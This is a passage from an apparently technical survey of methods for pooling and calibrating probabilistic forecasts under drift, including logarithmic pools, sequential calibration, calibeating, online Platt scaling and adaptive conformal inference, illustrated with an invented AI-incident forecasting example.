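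### Logarithmic and beta-transformed pools

A logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the probabilities and rescales the result. For a yes-or-no event, this amounts to averaging log odds:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σ wᵢ ln(pᵢ/(1 − pᵢ)),

where the weights wᵢ sum to one. It takes extreme forecasts more seriously than the linear pool does. In an example from Neyman and Roughgarden (2022), in *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses*, one expert gives an outcome 0.1% and another gives it 50%. With equal weights, the linear pool says 25% and the logarithmic pool 3%. If the first expert is calibrated, 0.1% reflects strong evidence, while 50% reflects none, so the lower figure is more sensible.

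The difference between logarithmic and linear pooling matters even more when experts nearly rule out different outcomes. If there are three possible outcomes, one expert might consider the first almost impossible and the other two equally likely, while a second expert considers the second almost impossible and the other two equally likely. The logarithmic pool then gives the third outcome a probability of about 95%, while the linear pool gives it 50%.

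The choice of pooling method also depends on the scoring rule. Neyman and Roughgarden explain that the logarithmic pool guarantees the largest possible improvement over trusting an expert at random under log loss, while the linear pool does so under the Brier score. But in a logarithmic pool, any expert with positive weight can set an outcome's combined probability to 0% by giving it 0%, so one overconfident forecaster could remove a serious AI risk from the combined forecast.

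The beta-transformed linear pool, which Ranjan and Gneiting proposed, starts from the linear pool and corrects it with a curve. If x is the linear pool's probability, the new forecast is B(x), where B is the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution with two adjustable parameters, a and b. With a = b = 1, nothing changes. With a = b = 3, the curve is

B(x) = 10x³ − 15x⁴ + 6x⁵,

which moves probabilities away from 50%. The table compares the pools with the correct answer for calibrated experts who have independent evidence about an event that starts with an even chance.

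| Experts' forecasts | Linear | Logarithmic | Beta-transformed, a = b = 3 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 80% | 80% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| 80% and 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% and 10% | 10% | 10% | 0.9% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% and 50% | 25% | 3% | 10% | 0.1% |

The logarithmic pool does not fix the original example, because its weights also sum to one. Bayes' rule for independent evidence would give each of the two experts a weight of one, for a total of two. *Aggregating forecasts*, an online summary of research on pooling, describes a method whose weights can total more than one, because it averages the log odds and multiplies the average by a factor fitted to past data. On real forecasts, this method had a lower Brier loss than the mean, the median, the logarithmic pool and the beta-transformed pool.

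The best factor in that work lay somewhere between 1.161 and 3.921. The lower figure turns a unanimous forecast of 80% into 83%, and the higher one turns it into 99.6%. A unanimous 10% becomes 7% with the lower factor and 0.02% with the higher. For a rare harm, the choice of factor could matter more than any choice of weights.

For rare events, the correction may move the forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose serious incidents normally occur in 2% of months, and two calibrated experts with independent evidence both say 10%. Each has found evidence that raises the odds more than fivefold, so the correct combined forecast is 38%. A method that pushes forecasts away from 50% would instead lower the combined forecast below 10%. The correction has to push forecasts away from the base rate, which becomes uncertain when conditions change.

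The beta-transformed pool can handle this case because a and b need not be equal. With a = 1 and b = 4.5, it turns 10% into 38%. But someone has to estimate a, b and the experts' weights from past outcomes.

Gneiting and Ranjan tested the approach in a simulation with three calibrated experts, who shared one piece of information and each had one of their own. They fitted the pools to 500 cases and tested them on another 500. The average log loss was 1.99 for the best single expert, 1.92 for the linear pool and 1.89 for the beta-transformed pool. The beta-transformed pool was close to calibrated, with a typical stated standard deviation of 1.57, compared with 1.94 for the linear pool. At one outcome a month, 500 cases would take more than 40 years to collect.

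### Learning logarithmic weights online

The ln N bound for Bayes' rule does not apply to logarithmic pools, so Neyman and Roughgarden developed a separate algorithm that learns the pool's weights under log loss. They compare it with the best fixed weights in hindsight. The algorithm must set the weights before it receives the forecasts. Otherwise it could adjust them each time to imitate another pool, such as the linear one.

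Without further assumptions, no algorithm can keep regret low in this setting. Suppose there are two experts, and one has at least half the weight in the first round. An adversary makes that expert give an outcome a probability of e^(−T), makes the other say 50%, and then lets the outcome happen. The logarithmic pool's probability is at most about e^(−T/2), so the combiner loses at least about T/2 in a single round. The other expert loses only 0.69 and forecasts perfectly from then on, so the combiner can never make up the difference. A linear pool would avoid such a large loss because the second expert's 50% would keep the pool's probability at about 25% with equal weights, or proportionally lower if that expert had less weight.

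Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require every expert to be calibrated. In each round, the adversary chooses how the forecasts and the outcome depend on one another, subject to this condition, but the outcome itself is random. The attack then almost never succeeds, because an outcome that a calibrated expert gives probability e^(−T) happens with only that probability. For a yes-or-no event, a calibrated expert has at most a 2% chance of assigning a probability of 1% or less to the outcome that occurs. The experts' errors may still be correlated in any way.

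The algorithm, a form of online mirror descent, starts from equal weights. One version updates each expert's weight w as follows:

new w^(−3/4) = old w^(−3/4) + η × (actual log loss − predicted log loss) + c.

The predicted log loss is the expert's expected loss if the combined forecast is right, and c is a constant that makes the weights sum to one. When an expert's loss is higher than predicted, its weight falls relative to that of an expert whose loss is lower than predicted. In the invented example, experts A and C forecast 10% and 60%, and with equal weights their logarithmic pool is 29%. If an incident happens, A's loss is 1.56 above the predicted figure and C's is 0.29 below it, so weight moves from A to C.

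The expected regret is at most of order √T log T, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Neyman and Roughgarden also prove that no algorithm of this type with a constant step size can improve on order √T. These methods therefore cannot match the constant regret that Bayes' rule achieves for the linear pool.

The guarantee has no practical value for a short record. With three experts and yes-or-no questions, the constants in the proof are so large that the bound takes more than four billion rounds to become better than the bound for always saying 50%. The proof also requires a tiny learning rate. With A and C as the only experts, even an incident in every one of 60 months would move the weights only from 50–50 to about 48–52. A combiner could use a higher rate, but the proof would no longer apply.

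It is also a strong assumption that experts stay calibrated when conditions change. Expert A, who keeps forecasting 10%, is calibrated while the incident rate is 10% but badly miscalibrated once it jumps to 60%. Neyman and Roughgarden show that regret stays of the same order if no expert understates the probability of an outcome by more than a constant factor. A meets this weaker condition because it understates the new rate by a factor of six, but an expert whose probabilities for a real danger approach zero does not meet it.

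## Algorithms that guarantee calibration, and what drift costs them

Averaging the forecasts of calibrated experts does not produce a calibrated forecast, and experts rarely stay calibrated when conditions change. Another family of algorithms aims for calibration directly, without experts. These algorithms need only their own past forecasts and the outcomes, and their guarantee holds for any sequence of outcomes.

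### Why definite forecasts can always fail

In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid described a sequence that makes any forecaster who announces one definite probability per round badly calibrated. The event happens whenever the forecast is below 50% and does not happen whenever it is 50% or higher. Events given a 30% chance, for example, always happen. The ℓ1 calibration error, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, is at least 0.5 however long the sequence runs.

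Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that no prior makes a Bayesian forecaster calibrated on every sequence. Hedge, Bayes' rule and Fixed Share have the same weakness, because anyone who knows the experts' forecasts can work out the combined forecast in advance and pick the opposite outcome. The regret bounds still hold on such a sequence, but only because every expert does almost as badly as the combiner.

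Foster and Vohra (1998) showed in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can stay calibrated against the adversary by drawing each forecast at random. The adversary may know the odds of the draw but must fix the outcome before seeing which forecast is drawn. Drawing between two neighbouring values, such as 49% and 51%, is enough. Dawid's rule then no longer works, because the adversary can't tell which side of 50% the forecast will fall on.

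### A version based on multiplicative weights

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Swap Multicalibration of Elicitable Properties*, describe a simple algorithm of this kind. It divides the probabilities from 0 to 100% into N equal bins and runs multiplicative weights over two "experts" per bin. These are not forecasters but error records. One gains weight when forecasts in its bin turn out too high, the other when they turn out too low. Each round has four steps:

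1. For each bin, subtract the weight of "too low" from the weight of "too high". A negative balance means that forecasts in this bin have mostly been too low.
2. Find two neighbouring bins between which the balance changes sign. If even the lowest bin has a positive balance, use the lowest bin, and if even the highest has a negative one, use the highest.
3. Choose one of the two bins at random, with odds that depend on the other bin's balance: the larger the imbalance in one bin, the more often the algorithm picks its neighbour. The forecast is the upper end of the chosen bin.
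4. After the outcome, update the records of both bins in proportion to the error and to the chance that each bin had of being chosen.

Suppose there are ten bins, and the balance changes sign at 30%:

| Bin | Weight of "too high" | Weight of "too low" | Balance | Chance of choosing this bin | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–30% | 4% | 12% | −8 | 20% | 30% |
| 30–40% | 5% | 3% | +2 | 80% | 40% |

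The algorithm measures the error from 30%, where the two bins meet. If an incident happens, 30% was too low by 0.7. This increases the existing imbalance in the lower bin by 0.2 × 8 × 0.7 = 1.12 and reduces the imbalance in the upper bin by 0.8 × 2 × 0.7 = 1.12. If no incident happens, 0.3 replaces 0.7 and the directions reverse, but the two amounts still cancel, so the adversary's choice doesn't change the weighted total of the errors.

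With a plain multiplicative update and η = 0.5, the incident raises the "too low" weight in the upper bin from 3% to 4.0% and lowers the "too high" weight from 5% to 3.8%, before rescaling. The balance of that bin becomes slightly negative, so the next forecast moves up.

Since the weighted total of the errors stays close to zero, the regret bound for multiplicative weights limits the error in every record. A bin that the algorithm has used n times has a total error of order √n, plus at most n/N from rounding to the end of the bin. Hu and colleagues point out that a forecaster who knew the true probability in every round and rounded it to the nearest grid value would have the same two errors, one from chance and one from rounding.

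The total error over all N bins is of order √(NT) + T/N. More bins reduce the rounding error but leave fewer rounds in each bin to average out chance. About T^(1/3) bins, or ten for 1,000 rounds, balance the two effects and give a total error of order T^(2/3). Hu and colleagues use a refined form of multiplicative weights whose bound for each record depends on how often its bin was used. Hedge's bound would allow an error of order √T even in rarely used bins, so the same calculation would give a weaker bound on total error, of order T^(3/4).

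### How fast the error can shrink

Papers on this subject usually report total error over T rounds, so a total of T^(2/3) is an average gap of T^(−1/3) per round. The table converts the main results into average gaps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Result | Total ℓ1 error | Average gap, 1,000 rounds | Average gap, 60 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foster and Vohra; Hu and colleagues | at most T^(2/3) | 0.100 | 0.26 |
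| Best proven upper bound (October 2026) | at most T^0.663 | 0.097 | 0.25 |
| Best proven lower bound | at least T^0.544 | 0.043 | 0.15 |
| Fair coin tosses | at least T^0.5 | 0.032 | 0.13 |

No one improved the T^(2/3) bound for more than two decades. *Breaking the $T^{2/3}$ Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan, Golowich and colleagues, 2024) lowered the exponent by a small, unspecified amount, but proved only that a suitable forecaster exists. *Efficient Sequential Calibration with $O(T^{2/3-\epsilon})$ Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave an efficient algorithm for achieving such a bound, with a total running time of roughly T^3.5. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent, 0.66294, but no efficient algorithm. For 1,000 rounds, this exponent improves on T^(2/3) by less than 3%, so its value is almost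 entirely theoretical.

The improved bounds come from offsetting earlier errors. Suppose events happened more than 40% of the time when the forecast was 40%, so those forecasts were too low. If the chance of an event later drops to 30%, the forecaster can say 40% again. That forecast is too high, which offsets part of the earlier error. Dagan and colleagues modeled this as a game in which one player places plus and minus signs on a row of cells. The cells stand for probabilities, and the signs stand for errors that have not yet been offset. Each new sign allows the player to remove minus signs to its left and plus signs to its right. A strategy that leaves few signs on the board yields a well-calibrated forecaster. In their proof, the forecaster is told the true chance in each round but sometimes states a different number to improve its calibration.

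Dagan and colleagues also proved the lower bound of T^0.544, which holds even if the adversary fixes the whole sequence in advance.

### A measure that tolerates small differences

The ℓ1 error treats 49% and 51% as unrelated forecasts. Tiny differences between forecasts near 50% can therefore raise it from zero to about 0.5, as Ji and Gu point out in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026).

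Distance to calibration avoids this problem. It is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. Suppose a forecaster facing Dawid's sequence alternates between 49% and 51%. The event happens after every 49% forecast and never after a 51% forecast, so the ℓ1 error is 0.51. Moving every forecast by one point to 50% would make them perfectly calibrated, so the distance is 0.01 per round.

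Under this measure, the forecaster no longer has to randomise. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining $2\sqrt{T}+1$ Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple deterministic algorithm whose distance never exceeds 2√T + 1 after T rounds. The bound has no hidden constants and comes to 0.064 per round after 1,000 rounds and 0.27 after 60.

Ji and Gu proved in November 2026 that no forecaster can do better than order √T, even with random forecasts. When more events have happened than the forecasts implied, their adversary makes further events more likely, so the forecaster has to move even further from 50% to catch up. Once the gap reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end, so the gap cannot shrink.

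Most people who act on a forecast treat 49% and 51% alike, so distance to calibration is probably the better measure for them. But the results on drift are for the ℓ1 error and related measures.

### Measuring and paying for drift

The T^(2/3) rate covers even the worst possible sequence of outcomes. If the event rate never changed, a forecaster could predict the average of past outcomes, and the total ℓ1 error would be of order √T. Most real sequences lie between these extremes. Two papers from May 2026 give algorithms whose error depends on how much the event rate changes.

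Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, measure drift in two ways. C is the total deviation of the true event rates from their median, added over all rounds. W is the number of stretches during which the rate stays constant. A sequence that never changes has C = 0 and W = 1. Apart from constants and logarithms, the total ℓ1 error is at most

min{√T + (TC)^(1/3), √(WT)}.

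Suppose the rate jumps from 10% to 60% halfway through 1,000 rounds. Any value between 10% and 60% is then a median. With a median of 35%, each round deviates by 0.25, so C = 1,000 × 0.25 = 250, and W = 2. The first bound is 31.6 + 63.0 = 94.6, and the second is √2,000 = 44.7. The table compares this jump with other patterns over 1,000 rounds.

| Event rate | C | W | √T + (TC)^(1/3) | √(WT) | Smaller bound, per round |
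|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 0.032 |
| One jump from 10% to 60% halfway | 250 | 2 | 94.6 | 44.7 | 0.045 |
| 10%, with ten separate two-round spikes to 60% | 10 | 21 | 53.2 | 144.9 | 0.053 |
| Steady climb from 10% to 60% | 125 | 1,000 | 81.6 | 1,000 | 0.082 |

One large jump in the rate raises the bound by only about 40% over a constant rate, because it leaves two long stable stretches. The worst-case bound, which grows as T^(2/3), would be triple the constant-rate bound. A steady climb between the same two rates raises the bound much more, and counting stable stretches doesn't help there because the rate changes in every round. Nobody has yet shown whether these bounds are the best possible for intermediate amounts of drift.

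To obtain the bound with C, Liu and colleagues run the algorithm of Hu and colleagues with a finer grid. For 1,000 rounds, the grid has about 32 bins if the rate is constant and 16 if C = 250, compared with ten in the worst case. The extra bins don't add too much error because the algorithm rarely uses bins far from the true rate, where errors build up quickly in one direction. With a constant rate, it uses a bin 20 percentage points away at most about 25 times, however long the sequence runs, again ignoring constants and logarithms.

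Nobody knows C or W in advance, but a forecaster can measure its own calibration error as it goes. The method of Liu and colleagues starts by assuming a constant rate. If the error grows beyond what a constant rate could plausibly produce, the rate must have changed, and the method restarts. After several restarts it tries a run that allows for drift, first with a guess of C = 8, later with 64, 512 and so on. If the rate jumps only once, one restart should be enough.

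Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues independently reached the bound with W in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026). After comparing results, both groups found that their methods could give both bounds. Huang and colleagues' algorithm refines the grid as it runs. It starts with a single bin from 0 to 100% and forecasts the midpoint. It splits a bin in half once it has used that bin often enough for rounding to cause more error than chance does. Halving a bin's width quadruples the number of uses needed before the next split.

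This makes the algorithm slow to adjust at first. With 60 monthly questions, the forecast is 50% for the first six months and can't fall below 25% until month 28. In the invented example, where the true rate is 10% for the first 24 months, the algorithm would overstate the risk by a factor of at least 2.5 throughout that period. The formula also allows a large error. With T = 60 and one jump, √(WT) is 11, or an average gap of 0.18, before any constants.

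### Is calibration worth having without knowledge?

All these algorithms can make calibrated forecasts of AI incidents without any information about AI, so calibration is weak evidence of expertise. A funder who chose AI forecasters by their calibration alone could end up paying for a program that merely balances its past errors.

Drift makes this problem worse. In the invented example, expert B's constant forecast of 35% is almost perfectly calibrated over the 1,000 rounds with one jump, although the true rate was never 35%.

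Calibration is still valuable to people who must act on forecasts. Huang and colleagues explain that taking calibrated forecasts at face value is at least as good as using any other fixed rule for turning them into actions. This holds for every set of possible actions and every way of valuing the results, so users with very different stakes can rely on the same forecast.

Suppose protection costs 20 a month, and an incident without protection costs 100. Protection is then worth buying whenever the chance of an incident is above 20%. If the forecast is 10% but incidents occur in 30% of months, a user who trusts the forecast goes without protection and loses an average of 30 a month instead of 20. In general, the average loss from taking the forecasts at face value exceeds that of the best fixed rule by at most 100 times the ℓ1 error. This bound is about 4.5 a round for the jump halfway through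 1,000 rounds. For the 60-month example, it is about 18 a month, nearly as much as the protection itself, so the guarantee has almost no value over such a short record.

Users of a perfectly calibrated forecast can still spend more than they would if they knew the true rates. A user who receives the constant 35% forecast buys protection in all 1,000 rounds and spends 20,000. A user who received the true rates would go without protection in the first half, at an expected cost of 5,000, and spend 10,000 on protection in the second half. This would reduce the total expected cost by a quarter, but calibration guarantees do not ensure any of that saving.

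A stricter standard, multicalibration, can make the forecast reflect some of this information. It requires calibration within chosen groups of rounds as well as overall. If one group consists of the rounds in which a particular expert forecast more than 50%, and that expert noticed the jump, a constant forecast of 35% fails. The algorithm of Huang and colleagues can meet such requirements for many groups at once, with a worst-case error of order T^(2/3). But someone has to choose the groups, and each contains fewer outcomes than the full record. Calibeating is more direct because it corrects the probabilities of a forecaster who already has useful information.

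## Correcting and weighting experts at the same time

A program that only balances its own past errors can be well calibrated but useless, because it may give wet and dry days the same forecast. *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2023) tested such a program on Pittsburgh rain records from 2008 to 2012. After about 2,000 forecasts, it gave a 35% chance of rain every time, close to the actual frequency of 37%. Calibeating starts with a forecaster who can tell wet days from dry ones, keeps the forecaster's grouping of days, and corrects only the probabilities.

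### Correcting one expert

In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) group past rounds by the probability that the expert stated. When the expert repeats a probability, Foster and Hart replace it with the frequency of events in the past rounds where the expert stated it.

Suppose an expert has said 10% ten times, and an incident followed three of those forecasts. The next time the expert says 10%, the corrected forecast is 30%. The expert's total Brier loss over the ten rounds was 3 × 0.81 + 7 × 0.01 = 2.5. A forecast of 30% each time would have lost 3 × 0.49 + 7 × 0.09 = 2.1. The difference of 0.4 is the expert's calibration error, and the remaining 2.1 is the refinement.

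Nobody knew at the start that 30% was the right label, so an online correction has to learn it. Foster and Hart show that this costs little. On the i-th use of a value, forecasting the running average adds at most 1/i to the loss, compared with the label that is best in hindsight. After n uses, the additions come to at most 1 + ½ + … + 1/n, which is no more than ln n + 1. A slightly different rule cuts this limit to a quarter by starting every group at 50%:

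corrected forecast = (events so far + ½) / (uses so far + 1).

After three incidents in ten uses, it gives 3.5/11, or 32%.

The correction takes some time to reduce the loss. If the three incidents came in rounds 3, 6 and 9, this rule would have lost 2.67 over the ten rounds, more than the uncorrected expert. With nine incidents in 30 uses, the perfect label would reduce the loss by 1.2 and learning it would add back at most 1.1, so by then the correction is certain to have helped.

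The guarantee holds for any sequence of forecasts and outcomes, and it doesn't require the expert to state probabilities. Foster and Hart note that a label such as "a red day" would work as well as a number, because the forecasts only serve to sort cases into groups. An expert who says 90% exactly when the event doesn't happen therefore becomes very useful after correction. But the expert has to repeat values, or the groups will contain no earlier outcomes to learn from, so a combiner may have to round the forecasts first.

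### Correcting several experts

With several experts, Foster and Hart's simplest method groups the rounds by the combination of forecasts the experts gave. This grouping can uncover information that no single expert has. In the earlier example of two calibrated experts with independent evidence, the corrected forecast for the group "80% and 80%" would gradually move to the correct 94%. But three experts who each use ten forecast values produce 1,000 possible combinations, and five years of monthly questions would fill at most 60 of them.

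Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibeating Made Simple*, keep a separate table for each expert and then run an expert algorithm, such as the aggregating algorithm, on the corrected forecasts. The proof adds two bounds. The combined forecast loses little more than the best corrected expert, and each corrected expert loses little more than its own refinement. For Brier and log loss, the total excess is of order

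log N + |Q| log T,

where |Q| is the number of different probabilities that an expert uses over the T rounds. Chen and colleagues also prove an almost identical lower bound, with log(T/|Q|) in place of log T. Earlier methods were much worse in either N or T. Foster and Hart's more efficient methods had bounds that grew with N or √N, while Lee, Noarov and colleagues (2022), in *Online Minimax Multiobjective Optimization*, reduced the dependence on N to a power of its logarithm but had an excess that grew as T^(3/4).

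For Brier loss on yes-or-no events, the rule that starts at 50% and the aggregating algorithm together give a limit of (ln N)/2 + (|Q|/4)(ln(T/|Q|) + 1). The table shows this limit for 60 rounds.

| Values used by each expert | 3 experts | 300 experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.1 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 7.5 | 9.8 |

Going from three forecast values to ten does more harm than going from three experts to 300. With a short record, it is therefore better to round forecasts coarsely than to exclude experts. But if an expert can really tell a month with a 2% risk from one with a 10% risk, rounding both into one group loses that distinction.

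### Calibrating the combined forecast

The combined forecast may still be miscalibrated, as averages of calibrated forecasts usually are.

Chen and colleagues achieve calibration with a further algorithm for Brier loss. It mixes the combined forecast with a second table, which gives a suggested improvement for each probability the algorithm might issue. A two-expert algorithm sets the weights on the combined forecast and the table, and is designed so that its regret relative to the combined forecast stays constant, while its regret relative to the table may grow roughly as √T. The forecaster then finds odds over possible forecasts that this weighted mixture leaves unchanged, and draws the forecast at random from those odds. Since applying the mixture doesn't change the odds, no fixed rule for replacing each forecast with another value could improve the forecasts much, which is what calibration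 means under the Brier score.

For yes-or-no events, the excess loss remains of order log N + |Q| log T, and the total ℓ2 calibration error is of order √T. Ignoring constants and logarithms, this allows an average gap between forecast and frequency of 0.18 after 1,000 rounds and 0.36 after 60. Calibration algorithms that don't use the experts can reduce these gaps to 0.10 and 0.26. Chen and colleagues asked whether one method could match the best rates for both excess loss and calibration.

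Hu, Tian and Yang (2026) answered yes four months later in *Optimal Recalibration of an Online Predictor*. They correct each expert's forecasts, combine them and recalibrate the combination. After about 1/ε³ rounds, the average gap is at most ε and the excess Brier loss per round is at most ε², provided that no expert uses more than about 1/ε distinct values. They also prove that recalibration cannot achieve both targets in fewer rounds, apart from constant factors. Anyone who wants to preserve an expert's accuracy this closely therefore cannot achieve the slightly faster rates known for calibration alone. For 60 rounds, ε is about 0.26, which would be poor calibration for a rare harm.

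### Correction tables under drift

Calibeating's guarantee holds under any drift, but only because it compares the corrected forecast with the best fixed relabelling of the whole record. In the invented example, each expert always states the same number, so each table has one group and the corrected forecast is the frequency of incidents so far. All three corrected forecasts are therefore the same, and weighting them makes no difference. Three years after the jump to 60%, the corrected forecast is just under 40%, compared with 54% for Fixed Share on the original forecasts. The correction improves A's forecast, which is still 10%, but worsens C's, which has been right since the jump.

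A long record makes the problem worse. Hu, Tian and Yang tested their methods over 200,000 rounds on a neural network that distinguishes cats from dogs. Halfway through, they began flipping each label with 20% probability. Calibeating lowered the network's Brier score over the whole run. But suppose the network's "95% dog" was accurate before the change. The correct figure afterwards is 0.95 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 77%, and a plain table would still give 86% at the end, after 100,000 rounds under the new conditions.

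Fixed Share can run inside the tables. Chen and colleagues prove their result for one expert by running a separate copy of a learning algorithm for each stated value and adding up the regrets. They state this only for ordinary regret, but the same addition works for tracking regret. For example, a combiner could treat the eleven labels 0%, 10%, and so on up to 100% as experts within each group.

For expert A in the invented example, labels of 10% before the jump and 60% after it would lose about 10.5 over 60 months. Fixed Share with α = 0.05 adds at most 5.3, for a guaranteed limit of 15.8. The best single label would lose 14.3, and the plain table adds at most 1.3, for a limit of 15.6. These limits are so close that they give no reason to prefer Fixed Share over five years, even with a jump this large. Fixed Share has an advantage only if the new conditions last longer or if it does better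 than its worst case.

A combiner could also count only the most recent uses of each value. This is sensible, but none of these papers proves a bound for correction tables with windows. The trade-off between noise and lag that Wang and colleagues derived for memory lengths probably applies here too. In practice, the corrections would be noisy. If the true frequency is 30%, the average outcome over the last ten uses has a standard error of 14 percentage points, and an expert who uses five values equally often would take 50 months to provide ten uses of each.

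### Online Platt scaling

Platt scaling needs less data because it fits one curve to all of an expert's forecasts. It turns a forecast p into p′ by the formula

ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = a ln(p/(1 − p)) + b.

A value of a below 1 pulls overconfident forecasts towards 50%, a value above 1 pushes forecasts away from 50%, and a positive b raises all forecasts. With a = 1 and b = 1.35, a forecast of 10% becomes 30%, 2% becomes 7% and 30% becomes 62%. The outcomes of ten 10% forecasts therefore also change the correction for values the expert has rarely used. This helps if the expert understates every risk in the same way, but does harm if only the 10% forecasts are off.

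Analysts usually fit a and b once, on past data. Gupta and Ramdas update them after every outcome with an online version of Newton's method. The method's regret in log loss, relative to the best fixed pair, grows only with ln T. But the constants are large. Even if the comparison covers only pairs with a² + b² ≤ 1, the upper bound on regret after 60 rounds is 105, while the total log loss from always forecasting 50% is only 42.

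The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Gupta and Ramdas used four public datasets, on bank marketing, credit default, customer churn and fetal health. They created drift by sorting the cases. In the marketing data, for instance, they put 12,000 bank customers roughly in order of age, trained a model on the first 1,000 and asked it to predict which later customers would open a term deposit. They compared five sets of forecasts:

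- the model's own forecasts
- fixed Platt scaling, fitted once on the next 1,000 cases (300 for fetal health)
- Platt scaling refitted on all data so far, every 500 cases (100 for fetal health)
- online Platt scaling
- online Platt scaling followed by calibeating, with ten groups of equal width.

Over 100 runs, online Platt scaling had a lower calibration error than the first three methods on all four drifting datasets, and adding calibeating reduced the error further. Sharpness, which measures from 0 to 1 how well the forecasts separate events from non-events, fell by only about 0.005. When Gupta and Ramdas shuffled the cases to remove the drift, the differences between the first four methods narrowed, but the version with calibeating was still the best.

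Periodic refitting did almost as well as online updating on the real datasets, so most of the benefit there came from changing the correction over time. On some artificial data, refitting did much worse than online updating. In another artificial test, the inputs drifted until the model's predictions were the opposite of the truth, and online Platt scaling learned to reverse them.

These results are encouraging for cases where conditions drift gradually and thousands of outcomes arrive quickly. They are weaker evidence that the method would cope with a sudden jump after a long stable period, because it never discards old data and its steps shrink as evidence builds up. Gupta and Ramdas suggest algorithms that favour recent data as a next step.

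### Correcting intervals

Some forecasts are ranges, such as "between 20 and 45 incidents next quarter, with 90% confidence". For 90% coverage, conformal prediction uses past errors to make the range just wide enough to have contained about 90% of earlier outcomes. This works if past and future cases are interchangeable, but drift makes them differ.

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, added a one-line update:

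αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here α is the desired miss rate, and αₜ is the rate the forecaster uses to set the width of the range in round t. (This α has nothing to do with the switching rate of Fixed Share.) errₜ is 1 if the outcome falls outside the range and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.45 percentage points, which widens the next range. A hit raises αₜ by 0.05 points, so nine hits cancel one miss.

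The coverage guarantee needs no assumptions about the outcomes. If αₜ drops below 0, the range becomes infinitely wide and can't miss, so αₜ stops falling. If it rises above 1, the range is empty and always misses, so αₜ stops rising. Since αₜ can never move far outside 0 to 1, the total number of misses stays close to the number the target implies. If αₜ starts at 10%, the miss rate after T rounds differs from the target by at most (0.9 + γ)/(γT). With γ = 0.005, this limit takes 18,100 rounds to fall to one percentage point. With γ = 0.05 it takes 1,900, but the width of the range then fluctuates more.

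The guarantee covers only the average over the whole stream, as *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out. A forecaster could satisfy it with infinitely wide ranges in 90% of rounds and empty ones in the rest. But when Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of 12 stocks, it performed well on all of them. They show four of the stocks in detail, chosen because the non-adaptive method clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage of these four over 500-day periods varied no more than chance would explain. One of the four was the mortgage company Fannie Mae, where the non-adaptive ranges failed to cover the swings of the 2008 financial crisis.

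The right step size depends on how fast conditions change. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts*, Gibbs and Candès (2022) give a later version that runs eight step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128 side by side and treats them as experts. It weights them exponentially by their losses, then shares a little of the weight equally among them, much as Fixed Share does. This bounds the excess loss on every stretch of a chosen length, and the bound depends on how much the ideal αₜ moves during that stretch.

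The sharing step helped in a simulation where the data made small jumps, then jumps 20 times as large, then small ones again. An earlier method that weighted step sizes by their whole record was slow to adopt larger steps in the second phase and never returned to small ones in the third. The version with sharing adjusted both times. However, it did slightly worse when nothing changed, and it loses the guarantee of exact long-run coverage unless the learning and sharing rates fall to zero, which Gibbs and Candès advise against when the pace of change may vary. They tuned it for stretches of 500 rounds, or more than 41 years of monthly forecasts.

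### A procedure that joins correction to weighting

For yes-or-no questions, a combiner can put these parts together as follows:

1. Round each expert's forecast to one of a few values, such as 2%, 10%, 30% and 60%.
2. Look up the corrected forecast in that expert's table.
3. Put the original and the corrected forecasts into one pool and weight them all with Fixed Share.
4. If users need a calibrated forecast, recalibrate the result with the method of Hu, Tian and Yang.
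5. After the outcome, update every table and every weight.

Keeping the original forecasts in the pool protects against the problem with expert C, whose forecasts were right after the jump until the table changed them. With three experts, this doubles the pool to six but raises the limit on tracking regret under Brier loss only from 3.9 to 4.7, for one change in 60 months and α = 0.05. This limit follows from the guarantee for Fixed Share, which holds for any experts, including corrected ones. The guarantee for step 4 also holds for any input, but it concerns calibration over the whole record, so the forecast may be badly calibrated for some time after a change. No theorem shows that the corrected forecasts will beat the originals over a particular period, and choosing the values in step 1 requires judgement.

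The combiner also needs a learning rate, which sets how fast the weights change. *When Individually Calibrated Models Become Collectively Miscalibrated* (2026) recommends a slow rate when the pattern of drift is unknown. In its simulations, five forecasters changed in quality suddenly, gradually or repeatedly, and half the theoretically best learning rate consistently gave the lowest regret. However, the simulations measured regret against the best fixed weighting, which favours slow rates. Tracking regret, which is measured against weightings that can change over time, would be a better test of the recommendation.

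## Late and rare outcomes

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the combiner receives each outcome before making the next forecast. But many questions about AI risk take years to resolve, and the combiner has to keep forecasting in the meantime. The most serious harms are also so rare that even a prompt outcome provides almost no evidence about who forecasts them well.

### A fixed delay

Suppose every outcome arrives D rounds late, so the combiner makes D more forecasts before receiving it. Weinberger and Ordentlich (2002), in *On delayed prediction of individual sequences*, showed that the best worst-case strategy is to run D + 1 separate copies of an algorithm in turn. With D = 2, the first copy forecasts in rounds 1, 4, 7 and so on, the second in rounds 2, 5, 8, and the third in rounds 3, 6, 9. Each copy receives the outcome of its previous forecast just before making another, so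 no copy faces a delay.

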